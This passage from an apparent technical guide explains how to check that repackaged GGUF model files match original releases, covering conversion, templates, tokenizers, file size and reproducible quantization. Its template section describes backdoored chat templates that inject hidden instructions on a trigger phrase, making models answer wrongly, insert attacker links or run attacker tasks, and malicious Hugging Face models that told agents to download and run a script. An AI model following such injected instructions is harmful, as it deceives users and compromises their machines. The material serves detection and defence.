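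Developers also pad embedding matrices with unused rows, often to reach a size that suits the hardware. llama.cpp's converter keeps these rows for most models and adds placeholder tokens to the vocabulary, but for Gemma 3 it removes rows that have no matching token. These rules have changed. While adding support for the Mamba architecture, llama.cpp's developers corrected how the converter rounded up the vocabulary size, and some files converted earlier stopped working.

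**Normalization weights.** Gemma's code multiplies by 1 + w, where w is the stored weight. The converter adds the 1 in advance so that llama.cpp can use its ordinary normalization. Other programs that read the converted file must not add it again. kitaekatt, a contributor to the inference engine vLLM, changed vLLM's code for Gemma 2 and 3 to add 1 to weights from the original release but not to weights from a GGUF file.

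Subtracting 1 from the copy does not always recover the original. The converter adds 1 in fp32, whose spacing just above 1 is 2^−23. A bf16 weight smaller than 2^−16 can have digits below that spacing, and the addition rounds them off. Adding 1 to the original in fp32 and comparing the result with the copy avoids this problem.

A few changes involve more than addition. For example, Mamba layers store the logarithm of a decay rate, and the converter exponentiates that value and writes the negative of the result. Math libraries can differ in the last bit of an exponential, so the checker may need to run the same software version as the repackager to get an exact match.

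**FP8 weights.** Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, come with 8-bit floating-point weights and a separate scale for each 128 × 128 block. Multiplying each weight by its block's scale gives ordinary weights, so the converted model has no scale tensors. An older version of the converter could not do this. In *DeepSeek V3 weight_scale_inv Tensor Mapping Issue*, howeirdo reported that the converter stopped with an error at the first scale tensor in Kimi K2.

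Expanding FP8 weights to 16 bits is not lossless, because it means multiplying each weight by its scale and rounding the result. In DeepSeek's format, a weight has up to four significant bits and its fp32 scale has up to 24, so the exact product can need 28. Of these, bf16 keeps eight and fp16 keeps eleven. Repackagers who convert to bf16 first and then to fp16 will get slightly different weights from those who go directly to fp16. To reproduce a file exactly, the checker has to round in the same order as the repackager.

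The pattern of mismatches often identifies a forgotten layout change. If only the query and key matrices differ, the checker has probably missed the row reordering. If every normalization weight is off by exactly 1, the offset is missing. Mismatches in nearly every matrix suggest a different revision or a fine-tuned model. Abliteration usually changes the matrices that write each layer's results back into the model's running state, so mismatches confined to each layer's attention output matrix and final feed-forward matrix are a reason to suspect it.

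### A published conversion reproduced bit for bit

Liu and Tsai tested whether an fp16 GGUF file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct published by a third party, bartowski, came from Qwen's original checkpoint. They converted a fixed revision of Qwen's release using the converter version named on bartowski's page. The result matched bartowski's file bit for bit, including the metadata. They ran the conversion twice, on a different machine from the one bartowski had used.

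They then repeated the conversion with a much newer version of the converter. The tensors were again identical, but the metadata differed, so the file hash no longer matched. A checker who doesn't know the exact converter version can therefore still verify the weights by comparing tensors.

A 16-bit conversion is easier to reproduce than a low-bit one because it involves no search for scales. Each weight has one correctly rounded fp16 value, which does not depend on the other weights or the processor type. But Liu and Tsai tested only this repository, and Qwen2.5 needs almost no layout changes beyond new tensor names. Their result is weaker evidence about architectures with stacked experts, FP8 weights or normalization offsets.

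The match connects bartowski's fp16 file to Qwen's release. Most people download the 4-bit file, which involves a further quantization step, and checking that step requires rebuilding the file.

### Tools and how they can mislead

The safetensors library and gguf-py, llama.cpp's Python package for GGUF files, can list and read tensors without loading a complete model. llama.cpp's llama-gguf-hash program prints a hash for each tensor. For sharded releases, llama.cpp's converter collects tensor names from an index file that lists which shard contains each one. A checker should compare the index with the shards' headers, since either could list a tensor that the other lacks.

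Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, can load a GGUF file and undo many of the layout changes. The documentation shows how to do this and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint. Its example loads the weights in fp32 and lists fp16 and bf16 as alternatives, but only fp32 avoids the rounding problems described above.

The automatic reversal depends on code for each architecture. The Llama version (Hugging Face, 2024) restores the row order only if it finds the number of attention heads in the model's configuration. Otherwise, it returns the rows still reordered and gives no error at that point. Transformers' *Fix : Nemotron Processor in GGUF conversion* added a missing step for Nvidia's Nemotron models. Until a library has the right step for a model, a faithful copy will appear to have altered weights.

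Some comparison functions are too lenient for checking a lossless conversion, which needs no tolerance. PyTorch's `allclose`, for example, accepts relative differences of up to 0.001% by default, plus a small absolute difference. That is useful for comparing calculations, but `equal` is the better choice for a lossless conversion.

Comparing the models' outputs is less precise than comparing their tensors. llama.cpp's guide to adding new model architectures recommends comparing logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. It also warns that models llama.cpp already supports can have small numerical differences that don't affect the quality of the text. A difference in logits therefore does not prove that the weights differ.

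Reading a file with two unrelated programs can expose errors in either one. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) loaded Qwen3-0.6B into PyTorch and into a separate framework written in another programming language, then compared the parameters one by one. Before training, the two programs computed the same loss to six decimal places.

Someone can also deliberately design a file so that two programs read different weights from it. *Proof of Concept*, a repository on Hugging Face, demonstrates this with GGUF metadata. The metadata entry named `general.alignment` determines where the tensor data begins. In the demonstration file, that entry has the value 4096. An earlier entry has the same name with a zero byte and the word "evil" added at the end, and its value is 32.

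gguf-py compares full names and uses 4096. The tested version of llama.cpp stopped reading at the zero byte when it looked up the setting, treated the first entry as the real one, and used 32. The two programs consequently started reading tensor data at different places and recovered different contents. When the order of the entries was reversed, both used 4096.

A dishonest repackager could use this method to place the original weights where a Python checker reads them and altered ones where llama.cpp does. Every tensor hash would match, but the user would run a different model. Ordinary conversion doesn't require a zero byte in a metadata name, so the checker can reject any file that has one there. Checking that the padding between the header and the tensors is empty also helps, because the second set of data would begin there. The most direct safeguard is to export the tensors with the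 same version of llama.cpp that will run the model and compare them with the original release.

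## Chat templates, tokenizers and other parts of the file that are not weights

A language model works with numbered tokens, so a program has to prepare its input and interpret its output. Before each reply, the program writes out the whole conversation as one text, and the tokenizer converts that text to token numbers. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Two files with identical weights can therefore behave differently if they specify any of the other steps differently.

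### What a GGUF file contains besides weights

The chat template is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja2. It lays out the conversation in the format the model was trained on, with markers for the start and end of each turn and descriptions of any tools the model can call. Gemma 4's template has about 250 lines, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (2026). The template runs again for every new message. Some files contain several templates, such as a separate one for tool use.

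The tokenizer data include a vocabulary, rules for merging characters into tokens, and a pre-tokenizer type, which sets how the program splits text before merging. Each token's number is its position in the vocabulary. If someone swapped the entries for "true" and "false", the model would receive "false" wherever the user wrote "true", and the two words would also be swapped in its answers.

Special tokens mark events such as the end of an answer. The program stops generating when the model produces the end token, so if the ID recorded for that token is wrong, the model may continue past its answer. Sampling defaults control how randomly the program picks each token. GGUF can also record the order of the sampling steps, which affects the output.

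ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification for the GGUF format, defines a few settings that are used directly in the model's calculation, such as the base frequency of the position encoding, a small constant in the normalization layers, and the number of experts that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Changing any of these makes the same weights produce different output.

| Part | Where to find it in the GGUF file | Usual place in the original release |
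|---|---|---|
| Chat template | `tokenizer.chat_template` | `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json` |
| Vocabulary and merge rules | `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, `tokenizer.ggml.merges` | `tokenizer.json` |
| Pre-tokenizer type | `tokenizer.ggml.pre` | `tokenizer.json` |
| End token | `tokenizer.ggml.eos_token_id` | `tokenizer_config.json` |
| Sampling defaults | entries starting with `general.sampling` | `generation_config.json` |
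| Calculation settings | entries starting with the architecture's name | `config.json` |

### Honest faults

A missing template can make a working model look broken. Patodiya tested a 3-bit and a 4-bit version of deepseek-coder-6.7B from the repackager TheBloke. Neither file had a chat template, so Ollama used a generic layout that differed from the one documented by the model's developer. With that layout, the models solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming problems, and 87% and 96% of their answers ran until they reached the length limit. With the right template, the same files solved 98 and 101.

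The effect of a missing pre-tokenizer type is less clear. Of the 26 Ollama builds without one, 12 were versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B. Ollama split their prompts by a generic rule, which changed 6 to 8% of the tokens, mostly in indentation and spacing. In a short screening test, 59% of these builds' answers were not valid Python, and about half of those failed on indentation. These failures suggest a tokenizer problem, but the other 14 builds, of deepseek-coder-6.7B and starcoder2-15B, also lacked a pre-tokenizer type and worked. Patodiya leaves the cause open.

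Template differences are common even among popular files. *ggufdoctor*, an open-source program that checks the templates in GGUF files, comes with a survey of the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, limited to two per publisher. In September 2026, the program could compare 185 of them with the models they were made from. Given the same test conversations, the templates in 26 of these repositories (14.1%) produced a different prompt from the original model's template. Weighted by downloads, the share was 26.8%.

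Twenty of the 26 differed in a conversation involving tools, and four of those differed only there. Someone who chatted with one of those four models without using tools would see nothing wrong. One was Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, which differs from Qwen's original release, so a mismatch doesn't imply that a third party made the file.

The program could not compare the other 215 repositories. In 71 cases the publisher named no base model, and in 59 the named model no longer existed on Hugging Face. The original was behind a license agreement in another 23 cases and had no template in 21. Most of the rest were not chat models. So for nearly a third of the 400 repositories, a checker would first have to work out which model the file came from.

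### Templates that react to a phrase

A dishonest repackager can change the chat template without touching the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this attack on 18 models from seven families. They added fewer than ten lines to each template, which inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the conversation if the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase.

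In one experiment, the phrase was a request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the phrase. On average, the models answered 89.6% correctly with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. Either change alone moved accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent. One model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

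Another hidden instruction made models include a web address the attacker chose in about 90% of answers when the address was visible and 81% when it was in a hidden comment. The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

The same method can redirect agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an altered template made two of three models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of trials. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%. In many of the other trials, it ran out of tokens while reasoning or worked only on the user's task. Without the trigger phrase, the rate was at most 0.8%. A defense that marks off untrusted text in emails and web pages made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrives as part of the system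 message.

When the phrase is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original, so no number of ordinary test conversations can expose it. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't expose it either. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files, the completed scan of a Phi-4 model showed no warning. The scanners look for malware signatures and unsafe code, but these templates contain only ordinary text and conditions.

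### The malicious models of November 2026

In the January 2026 survey, Hodgkinson had also looked for such templates and found none that were malicious. The scan read only about the first 20 MB of each file, so it could not have found anything at the end of a larger file.

On November 26, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), so it flagged about one in 45,000. The true rate could be higher, because a scan of this kind could miss a well-disguised template.

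An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file had a Windows remote-access trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that llama.cpp and LM Studio don't read. Its chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan. Loading the model didn't start the trojan unless the user also ran that command.

The other three models came from the account timdedid, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes them as byte-identical. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

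The download count also doesn't show how many people were affected. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. A copy of the malicious timdedid file, with the same SHA-256 hash, was still available from Ollama that day under another name.

Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on November 22 and 24 and replaced the templates on November 26. A user who compared only the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, although the trojan was already in the file. Cornelißen recommends that users record the revision and hash of the file they checked and repeat the check for every later version.

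All five models were labeled as uncensored or abliterated in their names, so their uploaders weren't presenting them as faithful copies of a developer's release. But a repackager could add the same template lines or trailing data to a file whose weights are a perfect conversion.

### Comparing templates and tokenizers

As with the list of tensors, the checker needs only the beginning of the GGUF file.

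1. Extract the template, tokenizer data and settings from the GGUF file, and get the same items from the original release at the revision the repackager used.
2. Compare the source text of the templates line by line. If a file contains several templates, compare each one.
3. If the text differs, run both templates on the same conversations and compare the resulting prompts.
4. Compare the vocabularies entry by entry, and the merge rules in order. Check the special-token numbers, pre-tokenizer type and flags for adding tokens automatically.
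5. Convert the prompts to tokens with both tokenizers and compare the token numbers.

Comparing the templates' source text exposes conditions that no test conversation triggered. Running the templates helps identify cosmetic differences, since two templates can look very different and still produce identical prompts. *ggufdoctor* compares only the prompts, to avoid counting cosmetic rewrites, so a clean result doesn't rule out a template like the one Fogel and colleagues built.

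The test conversations should cover more than a greeting. *ggufdoctor* uses ten, including a single question, a conversation with a system message, several turns, a list of tools, a completed tool call, and reasoning switched on and off. The checker should also give both templates the same date, because some templates insert the current one.

Identical prompts can still produce different tokens, as they did for the deepseek-coder-1.3B builds. Testing with text that contains indentation, numbers and several writing systems makes such differences easier to find. If the tokens differ even though the tokenizer data match, the software may be the cause. ggml warns that llama.cpp's tokenizer can be less accurate than the original.

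The token that marks the beginning of a sequence can also cause a false alarm. Some templates write this token, and a setting in the file also makes the program add one. llama.cpp removes the duplicate, but a checker who produces the prompt separately and then tokenizes it with Transformers can end up with both.

The chat template in the file may not be the one that runs. When a user imports a GGUF file with `ollama create`, Ollama compares the file's template with 37 known ones. If it is fewer than 100 single-character edits away from one of them, Ollama uses one of its own 19 templates instead.

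A download service can also supply a chat template that differs from the one in the model file. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user investigated odd behavior in bartowski's version of Gemma 4 26B. The GGUF file contained the full template, but Hugging Face's download service for Ollama supplied a separate 159-byte template with room for only a system message, a prompt and a reply. The command `ollama show --modelfile` prints the template that Ollama has for a model, and a checker should compare this template with the original too.

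### Edited templates that are repairs

Repackagers edit templates for good reasons, such as working around a bug in the program that runs the model, adding support for tools, or including a company's own system messages or safety instructions. In Hodgkinson's survey, the differences were in style or structure, usually because the publisher was preparing the model for different software.

A template can also differ because of the converter or the developer. SmartestWashingMachine's *fix* (2025) made llama.cpp's converter use the template file supplied with a model in Mistral's format, if there is one. Files converted before the change may contain a different template that the repackager did not choose. Developers also revise their templates, so a copy can match the release it was made from but differ from the current version.

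Someone therefore has to read the changed lines and work out what they do. A correction to the spacing around a tool description is easy to explain. Text that the template adds to the prompt needs more attention, especially if it appears only when the user's message contains particular words. Fogel and colleagues identify three elements that occur together in their altered templates, though each also occurs in legitimate ones: a loop through the messages, a condition that looks for specific text in what the user wrote, and an added system instruction.

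Automated tools can look for this combination. *c4nary*, for example, reads the template without running it and examines conditions that react to message content. Fogel and colleagues report that a scanner based on their three elements would have caught both altered files they checked. A careful attacker could evade the scanner by encoding the trigger phrase or spreading the condition over several parts of the template.

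A user who can't explain an edit to the chat template can run the model with the developer's template instead, using llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option. This overrides the embedded template, including any fixes it contains, so the user should test tool calls again afterward.

### Where the file should end

The list of tensors in a GGUF file's header also gives each one's position. The tensor data start at the next multiple of the file's alignment value, normally 32, and the positions count from there. The file should end where the last tensor ends:

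expected size = start of tensor data + position of last tensor + size of last tensor

Suppose the list ends at byte 5,950,000. The data start at the next multiple of 32, which is 5,950,016. The last tensor begins 1,800,000,000 bytes after that and holds 2,048 × 11,008 weights in Q4_K, which take up 88,064 superblocks of 144 bytes each, or 12,681,216 bytes. The file should therefore be 5,950,016 + 1,800,000,000 + 12,681,216 = 1,818,631,232 bytes long. If a tensor's size is not a multiple of 32, up to 31 zero bytes of padding may follow it.

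The trojan in Mir2k's files was 11.47 MB. In the first file, about half a megabyte of filler followed it, making the file about 12 MB too long. A scanner reading only the last few kilobytes would have found only filler. In the second file, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs detect. The size calculation works in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the extra bytes contain. Hugging Face shows each file's size, so a checker can do the calculation before downloading the weights.

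An attacker could also hide data in gaps between tensors, which the same list reveals. The metadata could hold hidden data too, because GGUF lets publishers add their own entries. The checker should list all the metadata entries and examine any that the converter doesn't normally write.

Safetensors once had a similar weakness. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that someone could append arbitrary data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. Düzgün notes that the library now rejects any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly. Programs that run GGUF files ignore any extra bytes without warning, so users have to check the file size themselves.

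## Rebuilding a quantized file from the original checkpoint

A quantized file never equals the original release, so a checker can quantize the release again and compare the two quantized files. If the checker uses the same inputs as the repackager and gets identical tensors, the copy's weights are an exact quantization of the original. The main difficulty is finding all the inputs.

### The inputs that determine the file

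Liu and Tsai treat the quantized file as the output of a function:

quantized file = quantize(weights, type map, importance matrix, non-weight parts, build environment)

The build environment covers the quantizer's version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor. With all five inputs fixed, llama.cpp's quantizer gives the same result every time, so if two rebuilds differ, at least one input differs. Liu and Tsai ran the quantizer ten times for each of 16 combinations of platform, build and format, and each combination gave the same hash every time. The number of processor threads made no difference.

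| Input | Where a checker finds it | Usual effect of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the developer's repository at the right revision | most tensors differ |
| Type map | the header of the quantized file | some tensors have a different format |
| Importance matrix | the repackager's repository, if published | many low-bit tensors differ |
| Non-weight parts | the original release and the converter | metadata differ, tensors match |
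| Build environment | rarely recorded | a small share of the weights differs |

A checker can start from the developer's checkpoint and repeat both the conversion to 16 bits and the quantization. If the repackager also publishes a 16-bit GGUF file, the checker can quantize that file instead, which is simpler but leaves the conversion unchecked. Liu and Tsai mostly used the second method. They tested the conversion separately for one model, and it matched.

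### A rebuild step by step

1. **Fix the revision.** Find out which original release the repackager used, download it at a specific revision and record the file hashes. If the model card gives no revision, the dates of the two repositories narrow the choice.
2. **Read the copy's header.** It lists the format of every tensor. Entries beginning with `quantize.imatrix` mean that the repackager used an importance matrix. Their absence is weaker evidence, because the quantizer has an option, `--hide-imatrix`, that leaves them out.
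3. **Get the importance matrix.** Download the file that the repackager used. A matrix computed afresh from the same text will not do, for reasons explained below.
4. **Build the quantizer.** Check out the llama.cpp release named on the model card and compile it. Keep a note of the compiler, its version, its settings and the processor.
5. **Convert the checkpoint.** Run that release's conversion script to make a 16-bit GGUF file. If the repackager published one too, compare the two before going further, so that a conversion error doesn't later look like a quantization error.
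6. **Quantize.** Run `llama-quantize` with the label in the file's name, such as Q4_K_M. llama.cpp's guide to the program covers the `--imatrix` option, which supplies the matrix, and `--tensor-type`, which sets the format of individual tensors. A Python package, gguf-clone's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates*, can take the settings from an existing GGUF file, which saves typing out hundreds of formats.
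7. **Compare tensors.** First check that the rebuilt header lists the same formats as the copy's. Then compare the shape and bytes of each tensor, and check the template, tokenizer and other metadata separately.

Even after a perfect rebuild, the whole-file hash may still differ because of the local path in the metadata.

Steps 4 to 6 may take several attempts. If the first rebuild fails, it helps to change one input at a time and count the matching tensors after each change.

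### What a match and a mismatch establish

When every tensor matches, the checker knows that running the quantizer faithfully on the supplied inputs produces exactly these weights. That rules out any later edit to the quantized weights, including edits much smaller than the rounding error, which no statistical comparison can rule out.

A checker who doesn't know the repackager's environment can quantize the original checkpoint with several software releases and compilers, and accept the file if its weights match any of the results. Each result is a faithful quantization of the original, so a file with identical weights is faithful too.

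However, the inputs are still unchecked. If the checker started from the repackager's 16-bit file, someone could already have altered its weights. Liu and Tsai also note that a dishonest repackager could choose an importance matrix for its effect on the rounding. A rebuild with that matrix would still match the repackager's quantized file.

A mismatch is much harder to interpret. It only proves that someone changed the file if the checker has reproduced every input and ruled out differences in environment as the cause. Otherwise, the checker may just have guessed the wrong compiler.

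The pattern of matching tensors helps narrow down the cause of a mismatch. Normalization tensors, which usually stay at 32 bits, don't depend on the importance matrix or the scale search. If they differ, the checker probably has the wrong revision. If the normalization and Q8_0 tensors match but the k-quant tensors don't, the importance matrix or the build environment is a more likely cause. If the tensor formats differ, the type map is wrong.

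If only some tensors match, those are still verified, because the quantizer handles each tensor separately, and only the rest need further investigation.

### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai counted how many of the 198 popular GGUF repositories in their sample recorded everything a rebuild needs. They chose one file from each repository, usually the Q4_K_M version, and checked whether the full-precision weights and any importance matrix the publisher had used were available, and whether the metadata recorded the quantizer's version and the build environment.

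None of the 198 passed. For 148 of them (74.7%), the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only the record of the version and environment was missing. The other 50 also lacked one of the source files.

The figure of 148 is generous because it includes repositories whose declared base model has public weights, and for a fine-tuned model that base may be the parent rather than the model the publisher quantized. Only 111 repositories contained a full-precision GGUF file.

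The zero, however, is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the compiler, processor or compiler settings. Its `general.quantization_version` field records a revision of the format, not the llama.cpp release, so no publisher could have passed using the standard metadata alone.

Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen named a llama.cpp release, and 18 of those cards used one of two publishers' standard templates. No card listed the compiler, the processor type or the setting for fused arithmetic. Sixty mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model.

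Some of this information may be recorded outside metadata and model cards, so a search limited to those would miss it. For example, IBM's public *gguf* repository contains the automated process that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models.

The census also measures disclosure, not whether a rebuild is possible. A checker can succeed by correctly guessing an unrecorded environment, and at least three of the 198 files were reproducible this way. Liu and Tsai don't know how many more there are, because finding out would require rebuilding every model whose sources are available.

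### Rebuilding eight published files

The trial that produced those three matches used four of bartowski's repositories, one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three for different sizes of Qwen3.5. Bartowski discloses more than most repackagers. Each repository contains a full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and each model card lists the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai rebuilt a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file for each model, first using only the information in the model card and then adding the type map from the published file's header.

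They repeated the work on an x86 Linux machine and an arm64 Apple computer. On the Apple computer, they compiled the quantizer with and without floating-point contraction, a compiler optimization that merges a multiplication and an addition into one step. The table shows how many tensors matched.

| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, with type map | arm64 default, with type map | arm64 without contraction, with type map |
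|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

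Using the model card alone, it was possible to reproduce only one file, the Q8_0 version of Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the four Q4_K_M files on either machine.

On x86, the type map resolved the remaining mismatches in the Qwen3.5 models, bringing the total to seven complete matches out of eight. On arm64, the checker also had to turn contraction off, and five of the eight matched completely. The 0.8B and 2B Q8_0 files each had one mismatched tensor on arm64, only because x86 and arm64 encode blocks of zeros differently.

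The same approach worked for bartowski's other formats. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B on x86. They reproduced none of them completely from the label alone, but reproduced all 23 when they used each file's type map.

They also tried IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, which bartowski had quantized with a newer llama.cpp release. When they rebuilt the Q4_K_M file from the card alone, 263 of 363 tensors matched, and with the type map all 363 did. Here bartowski had given the attention tensors extra bits, so the exceptions differed from those for Qwen3.5.

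These results are encouraging for recent files, but they all come from one repackager with unusually good documentation. Supplying the type map means copying the repackager's choice of format for each tensor. This doesn't weaken the check, because the formats determine only how finely the quantizer rounds each tensor, and a checker can see from the header if any tensor's format is suspiciously coarse.

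### How one rounding step changes the weights

Computers store a limited number of digits, so they round after almost every operation. To calculate a × b + c, they normally round once after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which does both operations and rounds only at the end. It is usually faster and slightly more accurate, but the last digit of its result can differ. In floating-point contraction, the compiler substitutes this instruction for the separate operations without the programmer asking for it.

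Even a difference in the last digit can change the values stored in a k-quant. The quantizer uses the result to choose a scale, rounds that scale to one of 64 levels, and then rounds every weight in the sub-block to a code. The difference can move a value across a boundary in either rounding step.

The least-squares formula for the scale subtracts one product from another and divides by D. Suppose the products are exactly 2.508 and 1.704, D is 20, and the computer keeps three significant digits (the quantizer's 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven). Both builds round the second product to 1.70, but only the separate calculation rounds the first. In this example, the superblock stores scales in units of 0.00089, and both builds use the same minimum.

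| Step | Separate operations | Fused operation |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 2.51 | 2.508 |
| Minus the second product | 0.81 | 0.808 |
| Scale, after dividing by 20 | 0.0405 | 0.0404 |
| Scale in units of 0.00089 | 45.51 | 45.39 |
| Stored multiple | 46 | 45 |
| Scale after storage | 0.04094 | 0.04005 |
| A weight 0.101 above the minimum, in steps | 2.47 | 2.52 |
| Code | 2 | 3 |
| Recovered weight, above the minimum | 0.0819 | 0.1202 |

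The two scales differ by about 0.2% before storage and about 2% afterward. The weight then moves by almost a whole step because it lay near the boundary between two codes. Most weights in the sub-block would keep the same code and shift only slightly with the scale.

The results can also diverge during the search for a scale. When two candidate scales have nearly the same total error, a change in the last digit of either total can determine which scale is selected.

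Whether the compiler fuses these operations depends on the platform. Every arm64 processor has the instruction, and clang uses it by default. The basic x86-64 instruction set doesn't include it, so an ordinary x86 build of a recent llama.cpp release rounds twice. Upgrading a compiler can also change the result. 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* reports that Apple's version of clang turned contraction on in version 14. Developers at 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, noticed when their software stopped giving bit-exact results, and turned the setting off again.

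Other fields have long had this problem. *Reproducible floating-point results*, a paper for the C++ standards committee, describes how it affects banks. If a business department approves figures calculated on one platform, a different result on another platform invalidates the approval.

Liu and Tsai measured the effect on llama.cpp by quantizing one 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on both of their machines, without an importance matrix. With default settings, the two machines produced identical files for Q8_0, which has no scale search, but different files for the other three formats tested.

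The metadata were identical in all the pairs, so only the weights differed. In the Q4_K_M pair, the bytes that store scales and minimums were the most likely to differ, at about 1.2 per thousand. The bytes that store codes differed less often, at about 0.34 per thousand, but made up 73% of the differing bytes because they take up far more of the file. The proportion of differing bytes increased with model size across the 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. For the larger two, Liu and Tsai compared builds with and without contraction on one machine, a substitute that had given exactly the same differences at 1.5B.

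### The proposed fix and its limits

In July 2026, GitHub user theadamdanielsson proposed a fix in llama.cpp pull request 25353. It compiles the file containing the quantization code with `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from fusing operations. When Liu and Tsai applied this setting, all four formats came out identical on both machines.

The loss in quality appears to be negligible. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity on 584 passages of Wikipedia text and got 10.744 with contraction and 10.750 without it, an increase of 0.06%. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, so the difference of 0.006 could easily be chance. They tested only the Q4_K_M version of the 1.5B model, but theadamdanielsson had also reported essentially unchanged perplexity.

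The pull request was still open in September 2026, so contraction remained the default on arm64. Checkers can add the option themselves when they compile the quantizer, and this will help if the repackager built a recent release on an ordinary x86 machine. If the repackager used an Apple computer with default settings, the checker instead needs an arm64 build with contraction left on.

Even if llama.cpp's maintainers adopt the change, a record of the environment will still be useful. The quantizer's rules and default type maps change between releases, and contraction isn't the only difference between processors, as the blocks of zeros in the Q8_0 files showed. The fix would narrow the possibilities, so the record would usually need to name only the release and one compiler option.

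### Why the older release did not rebuild

Every attempt to rebuild the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B failed. The default type map was already correct, and bartowski had published the weights and the importance matrix, so the build environment is the likely cause.

bartowski made the file with llama.cpp release b3772, which compiled the quantization code with an option called `-march=native`. This tells the compiler to use whatever instructions the build machine's processor supports. Two x86 computers with different processors can therefore produce different quantizers from the same source code. The newer releases in the trial compiled this code for a generic processor, so any ordinary x86 machine gave the same result.

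Liu and Tsai tried six builds of the quantizer, four for arm64 (from two compilers) and two for x86. Three of the six had contraction turned off. The default x86 build did best, matching 170 of 339 tensors. Turning contraction off on that machine reduced the matches to 141. Bartowski's build may therefore also have used fused operations, but with slightly different instructions or another compiler version. The trial can't confirm this.

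The same release also failed on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Four rebuilds of its Q4_K_M file gave three different results, and none matched the published file. All of them were genuine quantizations made from the same weights and matrix. The failure can't have come from the earlier conversion step, because the 16-bit file had matched Qwen's checkpoint exactly.

llama.cpp has since made it easier to avoid this option. bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, contributed a change that came out of work on reproducible builds for openSUSE, a version of Linux. Before it, compiling the program on different machines produced different binaries, which made results hard to verify. But a later change can't recover the environment of a file that someone has already published. For older files, a checker may have to try many processors and compiler versions,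 with no guarantee that any of them will match.

### Why the importance matrix has to be supplied

In principle, a checker who has the weights, the calibration text and the right release of llama.cpp could reproduce the importance matrix by running the model over the text and collecting the same statistics. Liu and Tsai tried this for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the text linked from bartowski's model card.

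The recomputed and published matrices both had 186 entries, with matching token counts for each entry, but none of the entries had bit-identical values. The matrices recomputed on the arm64 and x86 machines typically differed from each other by 0.0022%, less than half their distance from the published one. Turning off contraction on the arm64 machine had no effect.

The likely reason is the order of addition. Each value in the matrix is an average over a long text, and adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors split long sums in different ways. Liu and Tsai suspect that bartowski used a calculation path they didn't test, since neither of their machines reproduced the published values. Many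 people compute these matrices on graphics cards, which add the numbers in another order.

When Liu and Tsai quantized with the recomputed matrix, 141 tensors changed. The small differences in the matrix caused all of these changes, because every other input was the same as in the run that reproduced the published file exactly. A repackager who publishes the calibration text but not the matrix therefore doesn't give a checker enough to rebuild the file.

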